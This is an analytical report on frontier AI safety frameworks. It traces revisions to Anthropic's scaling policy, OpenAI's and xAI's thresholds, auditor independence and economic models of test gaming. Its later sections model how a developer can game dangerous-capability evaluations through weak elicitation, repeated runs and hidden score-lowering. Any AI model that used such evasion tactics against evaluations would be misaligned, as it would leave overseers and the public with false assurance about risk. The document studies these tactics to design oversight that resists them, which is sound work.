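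Karnofsky's account is rare first-hand evidence that a threshold can distort the measurement it depends on. He isn't neutral, since he had wanted to drop the pledge for about a year and cites the pressure as one reason to do so. But the admission also embarrasses Anthropic, which makes it more credible. Outsiders can't check his assurance that the pressure never changed a decision.

If a heavy penalty for crossing a threshold biases the test, the developer can reduce the bias by removing the penalty, but this also reduces protection. One critic, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues instead that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure a capability that might force it to pause, its experiment in governing itself has failed. On this view, the company should have kept the penalty and let someone else do the measuring.

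Zvi's main complaint is that the new policy requires nothing before a release. Anthropic promises to give a good argument, but it also decides what counts as one. The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that rivals pose anyway. Anthropic still promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has no strong argument for safety, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

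Other critics feel misled. In comments about *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one writes that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another is astonished that so few people mention the fortunes Anthropic's leaders stand to make from its stock market listing. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but says he never saw the policy as a promise to pause unilaterally.

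GovAI's reviewers initially reacted badly to the change but came to support it on balance. They think being honest about constraints is better than retaining a commitment that Anthropic won't follow, and they value the new risk reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they expect the change to make the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely, and they fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

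### Thresholds reworded before a risk report

Anthropic's log of changes allows a comparison of its earlier and later revisions.

| Version | Change | Effect on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months between tests instead of three, no sixfold buffer | Looser |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Tighter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | All sophisticated insiders excluded from the security standard | Looser |
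| 3.0, February 2026 | No pledge to pause, but regular risk reports | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Looser than the other reading |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can demand outside review and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold | Unclear |

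The April rewording matters because a company can double its researchers' productivity without doubling the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. A model could therefore have crossed the threshold if it referred to productivity, but not if it referred to the pace of progress. Anthropic says it only clarified what it had meant. Anthropic revised the threshold again in July.

According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in that report, but with less conviction than before because its best tests had saturated. It also rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic had reworded two thresholds in the months before it published these ratings.

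The rewording looks bad, but later events count against the simplest suspicion, that Anthropic changed the research threshold to avoid crossing it. In November, it declared that threshold met, under a definition that includes progress it only expects. In the virus trial, readers could work out the verdict under both the old and the new wording. For novel weapons, Anthropic could settle the question by publishing both verdicts itself.

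The August report also shows that it matters which risks get a threshold at all. Cyberattacks had none, yet they prompted more of the report's changes than any other risk. GovAI notes that version 3.0 had removed even the earlier policy's mention of cyberattacks, without explaining why.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes another way to relax a requirement. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "more protective".

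Such a clause is defensible because strict filters at OpenAI burden its customers and protect few people if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But the last condition is weak if the rival is careless. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 percent of attacks and a rival's stop 80 percent. OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stopped only 81 percent and still be more protective than the rival, but it would then let through 19 times as many attacks as before.

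The condition about overall risk therefore has to provide most of the protection, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. To do so, it would need to estimate how many attackers would use its model but not the rival's, for instance because its model is better or easier to get. If several developers have such clauses, each can also cite the others' adjustments to justify its own. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across developers.

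The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because it lets outsiders challenge the estimate before other developers follow. OpenAI doesn't always match the least careful competitor, as its pause in August 2026 showed.

### Bias or honest correction?

A developer should change its thresholds as it learns more about a risk, and its early ones may well have been too strict, so a single loosening proves little about its motives. If honest revisions were equally likely to loosen or tighten a threshold, five loosenings in a row would happen by chance about 3 percent of the time. But a developer that started out cautious would honestly loosen its thresholds more often than it tightened them, so five in a row would be more likely than that.

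A change to a threshold is suspicious if it comes just before a model would cross the old threshold, changes whether the model passes, and rests on an argument the developer could have made a year earlier. It is much less suspicious if the developer cites a new finding and the model would have passed either way.

By this standard, xAI's record is worse than Anthropic's. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework on cyber evaluations. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. It also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. xAI broke no rule by removing the thresholds, since they were only a draft, but the order of events is consistent with xAI removing them because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

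Anthropic's version 3.0 is harder to classify because the company removed a constraint before it had to obey it, which is suspicious, but also explained the change at length. Firstpost, a news site, reports that Anthropic's statement to the press cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, while Karnofsky presents the change mainly as a correction of design flaws. Both explanations can be true, because competition made the old commitment harder to keep, and that pressure distorted the assessments.

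A developer also has interests that favour caution. A catastrophe would ruin its reputation and expose it to lawsuits, and many of its staff joined because of its stated mission. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's old policy with getting the company's filters against weapons misuse built, which required work from many departments with other priorities. He thinks fear of embarrassment motivated much of that work and that an ironclad commitment wasn't needed.

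In a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, which Zvi reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists safety measures that he says hurt the company commercially. Its biology filters block so much legitimate work that competitors advertise their more permissive models to biologists. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against cyberattacks. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead.

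Amodei is defending his own company, and Zvi thinks other legitimate considerations forced the company's decisions in several of these cases. Still, a company that cared only about next quarter's revenue would not have kept those filters. The conflict of interest shifts a developer's decisions towards release, but how much varies between companies and over time. Outsiders can't measure the size of the shift from the company's own reports.

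### What experts and raters think

Experts take the problem seriously. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), published by the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 specialists in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Most of those invited belonged to an expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the others were AI researchers. Participants rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

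| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The first two statements had the highest averages in the survey and the last had the lowest. But it is easy to agree that conflicts of interest *can* influence a process, and the survey doesn't show how often they do. The people who chose to answer may care more about thresholds than others in the field, and Schuett and colleagues note that they never asked whether thresholds are a good idea.

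Private-sector participants were less keen on outside scrutiny. They gave an average score of 0.5 to the statement that a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else gave it 1.33. The comparison seems to include only about 12 private-sector participants and 33 others, because the published averages are all multiples of one twelfth for the first group and one thirty-third for the second, so it is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

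*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, looked at what companies have promised. It scored twelve frameworks from 0 to 100 percent on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher gave the initial scores, with a second covering governance, and two others reviewed them. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33 percent. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, xAI 16 percent and Cohere, in last place, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

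Independent checks were among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits, and all twelve scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

The ratings measure what companies wrote down, so a company can break a firm promise and still outscore one that kept a vague promise. They also depend on the choice of criteria. SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas another rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. It rated the version of Anthropic's policy that still contained the pledge to pause.

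### Laws, reviewers and embedded evaluators

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident.

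Both laws make it harder for a developer to abandon a threshold quietly. But they let the developer choose the threshold, and a ban on false statements does little to address weak elicitation or a favorable test result that occurred by chance. Developers can also decide which document the law applies to. Anthropic has written a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, and according to Calvin, that framework contains no binding provisions on internal use. Breaking a promise in Anthropic's better-known policy may therefore have no legal consequences under SB 53.

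Illinois SB 315 goes further by providing for audits. Their value depends on what the auditor examines. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but its policy limits this to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer can confirm that the company ran a test on time and sent the report to the board. The company can still pass that review if a poor test failed to show that its model was over the danger level.

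Anthropic's policy also requires outside experts to review the substance of a risk report if the report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, but since April the Trust has been able to demand a review whether or not these conditions are met. The reviewers see almost everything and have 30 days to comment, but the model may already be in use when they finish. Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could notice if the public version was misleading.

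An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a test while it happens. The main benefit is access to evidence that never appears in a report. Amodei called for embedded evaluators in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having them, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

| How a result can shift | What an outsider needs to detect it |
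|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Access to the model, and time to try better prompts and tools |
| Choice of test date | A schedule fixed in advance, and the history of the training run |
| Choice among runs | A log of every run, including those the developer discarded |
| Vague wording | A written interpretation from before the test |
| Late revision | A verdict under both the old and the new wording |

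Evaluators working on site at the company can get most of this, but a reader of the published report can usually check only the last item. However, evaluators who spend months with a team may come to share its views. They also depend on the company's goodwill if it can end the arrangement or restrict what they publish, so a public body should hold those powers instead.

### Who should pay the auditor?

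The best evidence on this question comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

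About half of the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the other half, the experimenters made several changes at once. They assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random selection of the measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but about 59 percent did. Many of the false readings lay just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

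An auditor whom the audited company chooses and pays can be almost useless, and a different arrangement can fix much of the problem. The experiment doesn't show which of the changes mattered most, so it doesn't rule out having AI developers pay for their own evaluation. They could pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body could assign the evaluators and pay them from it.

Anthropic's rules for reviewers address some of these conflicts of interest. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its success shouldn't depend entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies. But Anthropic still selects the reviewers, subject to the Trust's approval, and the rules don't prevent it from paying them. An evaluator that earns $2 million a year from a developer might expect a harsh report to bring a 30 percent chance of losing the next five years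 of work. That report would cost the evaluator $3 million on average. Assigning evaluators at random for a fixed fee would remove that cost.

AI evaluation differs from the Gujarat audits in three ways. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and enough auditors to assign at random, while only a few organisations can test a leading AI model, and many of their staff know people at the companies. An engineer who measures a chimney's particulates twice will get similar results, but a second evaluator with better prompts may get a very different score for a dangerous capability, and neither score is the true value. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them for exceeding a legal limit, whereas neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act limits a model's capabilities.

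Repeat measurements could still work for AI. A second team could rerun a random selection of a developer's tests, choosing its own prompts and tools. On the network test, the difference between two unbiased scores has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a single comparison is weak evidence of bias. Averaging 20 independent comparisons reduces the standard deviation to about 1.6 points. If the developer's scores were on average 5 points too low, the second team would very probably notice.

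## What do principal-agent models say about thresholds that resist gaming?

A second team that repeats a developer's tests can catch a biased score after the fact. A regulator can also try to design the threshold so that a developer gains nothing by seeking a pass it doesn't deserve. Economists and statisticians have worked on this problem mainly for drug approval, where the company that hopes to sell a drug also runs the trial. Only two of the new models below are about AI. One covers providers of AI services who secretly cut quality, and the other covers safety rules for AI products. The rest are borrowed from other fields, and their AI examples use made-up figures.

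### Tests that bad products stay away from

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, and Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study a game between a regulator and a company:

1. The regulator publishes a test and commits to its pass mark.
2. The company, which already knows whether its product works, decides whether to pay C to take the test.
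3. If the product passes, the company earns R. If it fails, the company has lost C.

Suppose a product that doesn't work still passes with probability α. By taking the test, its maker earns αR − C on average, so it has no reason to take the test if

α ≤ C/R

In an example from Bates and colleagues, a drug trial costs $10 million, and 5 percent of ineffective drugs and 80 percent of effective ones pass it. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug would lose $5 million on average by running the trial. Such companies don't run trials, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would then be ineffective, although the trial hasn't changed. Lowering the pass rate of ineffective drugs to 0.5 percent makes the trial unprofitable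 for their makers again.

The C/R rule doesn't include the harm from a bad drug. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, contrasts this with the usual way of weighing errors, which the cost-ratio rule follows. Under the C/R rule, the regulator doesn't have to decide how much worse one error is than the other, because makers of bad products never apply. Tetenov recommends the rule to regulators who don't know how many bad proposals exist, since anyone can think up thousands of worthless ideas. A regulator that knows some proposals are good does better with a slightly easier test, which lets more of the good ones through.

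That argument is weaker for AI, because only a few companies can build a leading model. But a single wrongly cleared model could do far more damage than one useless drug, so a regulator may still want to deter every dangerous application.

The result also depends heavily on the estimates of C and R. Tetenov calculates a level of about 15 percent for an average late-stage drug trial. Bates and colleagues assume that such trials cost $50 million, which gives a level of 5 percent for a drug worth $1 billion and 0.05 percent for one worth $100 billion. US regulators typically want two successful trials. An ineffective drug would pass both about 0.06 percent of the time, which is strict enough for all but the most profitable drugs. If one success in two trials were enough, the maker of an ineffective drug worth $10 billion could expect to gain $444 million.

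*Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025) finds a critical pass mark at which the pattern of errors changes. It applies its model to three major categories of drugs and concludes that the conventional 5 percent significance level fits their median revenues well.

### From useless drugs to dangerous models

Suppose a developer may release a model without extra safeguards only if the model scores below the trigger. If seeking clearance costs $5 million and clearance is worth $1 billion, C/R is 0.5 percent, so the trigger must be low enough that a dangerous model passes at most 0.5 percent of the time. On the good network test, with an error of 5 points and a danger level of 60, this puts the trigger at 47. The cost-ratio rule, with a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, gave 52.

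R is what the developer gains compared with its next best option. If the developer could add filters and still earn $950 million, clearance would be worth only $50 million, and the permitted pass rate would rise to 10 percent. The developer is therefore less tempted to avoid a safeguard that places little burden on customers.

Applying the drug example to AI assumes, above all, that the developer knows whether its model is dangerous. A company selling a placebo knows what is in the pill, but an AI developer may be as unsure about its model as the regulator is.

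It also assumes that only developers seeking clearance pay C. In practice, developers run most of these tests anyway for their own information, so only the additional cost of applying can deter them. If that cost is $100,000, the permitted pass rate drops to 0.01 percent and the trigger to about 41, so many safe models would fail.

A regulator could make applying more expensive by requiring a deposit, D, which the developer loses if the model fails. The condition becomes

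α ≤ (C + D)/(R + D)

If C is $5 million and the deposit is $50 million, a dangerous model may pass 5.2 percent of the time. But a developer whose safe model has a 20 percent chance of a false alarm would expect to lose $10 million of its deposit.

Tetenov shows that if good products earned their makers more than bad ones, the regulator could replace the test with a fee that only the makers of good products would find worthwhile. This is a poor idea for AI, because the abilities that make a model dangerous can also make it more valuable, so the developer of the most dangerous model might be the most willing to pay. For the same reason, R has to be the value of clearing a dangerous model, which may be higher than the average.

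### Penalties for a wrong clearance

If the developer expects to pay a penalty of L when a dangerous model has been cleared, it gains only R − L from the clearance, and the condition is

α ≤ C/(R − L)

An expected penalty of $900 million reduces the gain from $1 billion to $100 million. The regulator can then let a dangerous model pass 5 percent of the time instead of 0.5 percent, which raises the trigger on the network test from 47 to 52. Fewer safe models fail at the higher trigger, so a regulator should choose the penalty and the threshold together.

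The $900 million is the average penalty across all wrongly cleared models, including those nobody detects. If half are detected, the penalty for each of those has to be $1.8 billion. Raising a penalty above the value of everything the company owns adds no deterrence.

Lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation have a similar effect. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) lists them among the reasons fewer bad drugs may get through than the model predicts.

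Loosening the test in exchange for a penalty would be risky if developers are often mistaken about their own models. A developer that believes its dangerous model is safe will apply despite the penalty, and the looser test would clear ten times as many such models. For severe risks, a regulator should therefore add the penalty without loosening the test.

### Developers who are unsure or cautious

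The C/R rule can fail when a developer is uncertain about its product's quality, even if it judges the odds correctly. In an example from Tetenov, a trial costs the proponent 0.5, and approval is worth nothing to it if the product is bad, 1 if it is neutral and 10 if it is good. The regulator applies the rule to the neutral product and lets it pass half the time. A proponent who thinks its product is 90 percent likely to be bad and 10 percent likely to be good still gains 0.34 on average from the trial, because approval of a good product is worth so much. The regulator expects a net loss. Tetenov shows that the rule still works for uncertain proponents if the benefit of approval doesn't rise ever more steeply with quality, at least for normally distributed test results. AI markets in which the best model wins most of the customers may not meet that condition.

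Bates and colleagues offer a stricter rule for this case, based on what a company's decision to apply reveals. A company that pays C for a chance at R must think it has at least a C/R chance of passing. If dangerous models pass with probability α, the chance that a model is dangerous and passes is at most α. The share of dangerous models among those that pass is therefore at most

α ÷ (C/R) = αR/C

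To keep this share below 4.8 percent in the AI example, the regulator has to set α at 0.024 percent, which puts the trigger at about 43. The regulator doesn't need its own estimate of how many models are dangerous.

For drugs, Bates and colleagues would accept a share of up to 25 percent, because rejecting an effective drug also does great harm. Few people would accept such a high share for AI models that could help with a biological weapon.

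The bound holds if companies' beliefs are correct, or if the companies as a group don't lose money on their applications. The second condition is plausible for established drug companies but less certain for AI developers in a race, because they may accept losses to win customers.

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) extends the analysis to companies that dislike risk and don't know exactly how much approval will earn them. It derives an upper limit on the share of bad products among those approved, and shows that no general limit can be tighter. Risk aversion helps the regulator because a cautious company applies only if it thinks its chances are good.

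Risk aversion restrains the largest AI developers least. Suppose a developer values money logarithmically, one of the cases Shi and colleagues allow, so that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. If it has $10 million, it will spend $5 million on a chance at $1 billion only if that chance is at least 13 percent. If it has $100 billion, a 0.5 percent chance is enough, the same minimum as for a developer with no risk aversion. The analysis doesn't cover a company that likes risk, for example because it will go bankrupt without a breakthrough.

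### Menus, repeated tests and honest claims

A regulator can learn more from a developer's choice by offering several tests. In *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents*, Shi, Wainwright and Bates (2025) design menus of tests, each with its own price, pass mark and reward. They set the prices and rewards so that each developer does best by choosing the test that suits its own beliefs.

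Suppose a lenient test clears 5 percent of dangerous models and 95 percent of safe ones, while a strict test clears 0.5 percent and 76 percent. Clearance is worth $1 billion to a developer. A developer that sees a 10 percent chance that its model is dangerous would pay up to $176 million extra for the lenient test. One that sees a 60 percent chance would pay up to $103 million. If the lenient test costs $140 million more, the confident developer will buy it and the doubtful one will take the strict test. About 1 percent of the doubtful developer's models that pass will be dangerous, compared with 7 percent if it had taken the lenient test.

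Shi and colleagues show that a regulator can achieve this sorting at almost no extra cost to itself if it controls prices and rewards. If the rewards are fixed, as they mostly are when the market determines what a model earns, the regulator can separate only some types of company. The menu also can't correct a developer that is confident and wrong.

Repeated tests cause a different problem, because once a developer has built the software for an evaluation, another run costs very little. If it can make ten independent attempts for the same $5 million, a dangerous model has a 4.9 percent chance of passing at least once, even though each test clears only 0.5 percent of such models. The developer would gain $44 million on average by trying. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus show that if a study costs the same however many hypotheses it tests, the regulator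 has to tighten the significance level in proportion to their number. If the cost rises in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is needed. By the same reasoning, each of the ten runs may clear at most 0.05 percent of dangerous models.

In *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) study companies that can keep collecting data and stop whenever they like. Their method uses an evidence score that starts at 1. If the product is bad, the score doesn't grow on average at any point, whatever the company does. The chance that a bad product's score reaches 200 is therefore at most 0.5 percent, however long the company continues.

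Chugg and colleagues also allow rewards in stages. The regulator finds the most a bad product can expect to earn by dividing each reward by the evidence score it requires and adding the results. For example, a developer might receive permission for a limited release worth $100 million at a score of 40, and for a full release worth another $900 million at 400. The sum is $2.5 million plus $2.25 million, or $4.75 million, which is less than the $5 million it costs to apply. Staged rewards can therefore let a developer with a safe model start earning before the evidence is complete, while ensuring that one with a dangerous model can't expect a profit. But the method assumes the developer pays only once, at the start, and it requires data from every run, including those the developer would rather discard.

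Companies may also know how good their product is and have reasons to exaggerate. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, considers a developer that states the size of its technology's benefit before an experiment. Under a standard reward based on how well the results fit that claim, every developer with a useful technology does best by overstating the benefit. If the developer can also choose the noise level that the regulator uses to judge the results, even a useless technology can become profitable. For example, if the true noise level is 1.41 and the developer of a useless technology reports 1 and claims a benefit of 1, its expected reward is 1.65 times its costs.

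Ramdas constructs rewards under which developers do best by making honest claims and profit from useful technologies but not useless ones. An AI developer may understate its prior expectation of a model's score to justify a higher trigger, and similar rewards could help discourage this. Ramdas's rewards require that the developer simply maximises its average payout, that taking part has a fixed cost and that others can verify the experiment. Ramdas calls strategic manipulation of the data "arguably impossible to handle".

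### When the developer can lower the score

In most of the models so far, the company decides whether to take a test but can't change what the test measures. A real developer can change this by putting less work into elicitation, which is the main worry about AI evaluations.

The following model is only an illustration of this hidden effort. A developer can lower its model's score by u standard deviations of the test's noise, at a cost of ku²/2. The cost covers the work of hiding the shift and the risk of exposure, and k determines how fast it rises. If the score stays under the trigger, the developer gains B. For a model whose true level is d standard deviations above the trigger, the developer chooses u to maximise

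B × Φ(u − d) − ku²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The developer continues lowering the score until a little more effort would cost as much as it adds to the expected gain.

For a model exactly at the trigger, with B = 10 and k = 5, the best u is about 0.65, which raises the chance of passing from 50 to 74 percent. If gaming is four times as hard (k = 20), the chance rises only to 58 percent. The table shows other models for k = 5.

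| True level of the model | Best u | Chance of passing without gaming | With gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations below the trigger | 0.09 | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| At the trigger | 0.65 | 50% | 74% |
| 1 standard deviation above | 0.78 | 16% | 41% |
| 2 standard deviations above | 0.14 | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Gaming is worst near the trigger, where a small shift in score often changes the result. A model far below the trigger will pass anyway, and one far above it would need such a large shift that the developer hardly tries to game the test. An auditor with limited time should therefore look hardest at models that scored just under the trigger.

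A more precise test can make gaming more rewarding near the trigger. Suppose the error of the network test falls from 5 points to 2.5, and lowering the score by a point is as hard as before. For a model at the trigger, the developer still hides about 3 points, but the chance of passing rises from 74 to 91 percent because noise is less likely to undo the shift.

The danger is greater if the regulator uses the better precision to narrow the margin. Under the cost-ratio rule, the trigger could rise from 52 to 56, leaving a model at the danger level of 60 only about 4 points above it. The developer would hide 6 points, and the model would pass 77 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent under the old test and trigger. If the regulator introduces the new test but leaves the trigger at 52, the model almost never passes, because the margin that was meant to allow for noise also makes hiding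 enough points not worthwhile for the developer.

A wide margin stops working when gaming is easy. With k = 0.5 and the old test, a model at the danger level passes 92 percent of the time. Doubling the margin from 8 to 17 points only reduces the pass rate to 86 percent, because the developer hides more points. It also causes many more false alarms. An audit that makes gaming ten times as hard (k = 5) reduces the pass rate to 9 percent without moving the trigger. Such an audit has to examine the effort behind a score, for instance through run logs and random repeat tests.

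The regulator can also reduce B, the gain from staying under the trigger. If it replaces one large step with two smaller ones several standard deviations apart, staying under each is worth half as much. At k = 5, a model exactly at one of the smaller steps then passes 65 percent of the time instead of 74. Giving less weight to an easily manipulated benchmark works the same way.

The model is simple, and nobody has measured k for a real developer. It also assumes the developer knows its AI system's true level and the regulator ignores possible gaming when it reads the score. A regulator that knew k and B could correct for the expected shift, but developers that tested honestly would then fail more often and might start gaming too.

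*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies hidden effort in a real AI market, where a provider promises a customer a good model but can secretly use a cheaper one, and the customer can leave at any time. Simple payment rules fail to prevent this substitution. Suppose the customer pays for each solved task and leaves after the first one. The provider receives one payment either way, so it prefers the model with the lower cost per success. On the benchmark used in the paper, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeds 61 percent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50 percent, but Opus costs about 3.4 times as much per task, so the provider does better with Sonnet. Paying only for a perfect record also fails if the customer leaves after the first failure, because the provider then never gets paid.

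The contract that works bases payment on how well the results so far fit the promised model compared with the cheaper one. The provider then does better by serving the promised model, no matter when the customer leaves. The maximum payment has to be larger if the promised model costs more, or if the two models' results are harder to tell apart.

It is hard to tell from a score alone whether elicitation was careful or careless, which suggests that rewarding developers for results that look good on paper would be an expensive way to get honest tests. Velasevic and colleagues assume that the customer can measure quality and that the provider has only two options, though their experiments suggest that the contracts can sometimes deter other options too. Their paper isn't about safety, and a regulator, unlike a customer, doesn't normally pay the developer.

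### When a weak safety rule backfires

A safety threshold can also lead one company to leave safety work to another. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular setting, such as hospitals. Each can invest in safety, and the two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or for both.

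A numerical example shows how a rule can backfire. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns a profit of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

Now the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the requirement lets the builder add nothing and rely on the specialist to meet it. The specialist still makes a small profit by complying (3.6 − 3.24 = 0.36), so it stays in business. The builder earns 3.6 instead of 3, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

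If the regulator instead requires 1.2 from the builder and 2.4 from the finished product, each company adds 1.2. Each earns 4.8 − 1.44, or 3.36, more than it would without any rule, and the product is safer. Each company gains from the other's investment, but neither would invest as much without a guarantee that the other will do the same. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum levels for both companies can provide that guarantee.

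They show that the backfiring effect occurs across a wide range of settings, provided that without regulation the builder would invest something in safety and the specialist would make a profit. The numerical example fixes the revenue split, while in their full analysis the companies can bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule. Both assume that customers pay more for a safer product. This is plausible for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but less so for protection against a biological attack, which mostly benefits people who aren't customers. If safety brings in no revenue, the builder invests nothing in it, so a rule for the specialist can't reduce the builder's investment.

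Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator can measure safety accurately and punish any violation strictly. If the regulator has only a noisy test, both companies have a reason to influence the result. A rule that covers both should therefore include a check on how each company produced its results, especially the builder, because every specialist inherits the weaknesses of the builder's model.

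## What happened when Anthropic's measurements came close to its AI research threshold?

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. A doubling could put the company over its threshold for automated research. It would also make the margins for its other thresholds too small, because those margins have to cover growth in capabilities between tests. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data to find out how fast its research was moving.

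### What the threshold requires

Anthropic last revised the threshold in July. As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, it has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The company would then make two years of baseline progress in one year.
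- Automation is plausibly a substantial cause of this, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic can declare the threshold met before it has measured a doubling, because expecting one is enough. The cause only has to be plausible, not proven. But using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline, rather than the average, makes the threshold harder to meet.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

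In May, METR found that Anthropic's February report, which relied mainly on the survey of 16 staff, did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Apart from the faults in the survey, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possible danger of AI greatly speeding up research long before it could do all of it. METR advised the company to report evidence that would show such a speedup early.

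*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August report said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR was allowed to read. Its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

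Anthropic's public statement of "less than two" was consistent with its best estimate, but readers couldn't tell whether that estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. It also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

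Anthropic's Risk Report covered events up to July 15. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models at that cutoff was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers concerned leaned against that view.

A crossing can be plausible but still less likely than not. If the chance of a crossing was 40 percent, for example, Anthropic was more likely right than wrong when it said it was under the threshold. But METR calls this an early warning threshold, and an early warning should go off before a crossing is more likely than not.

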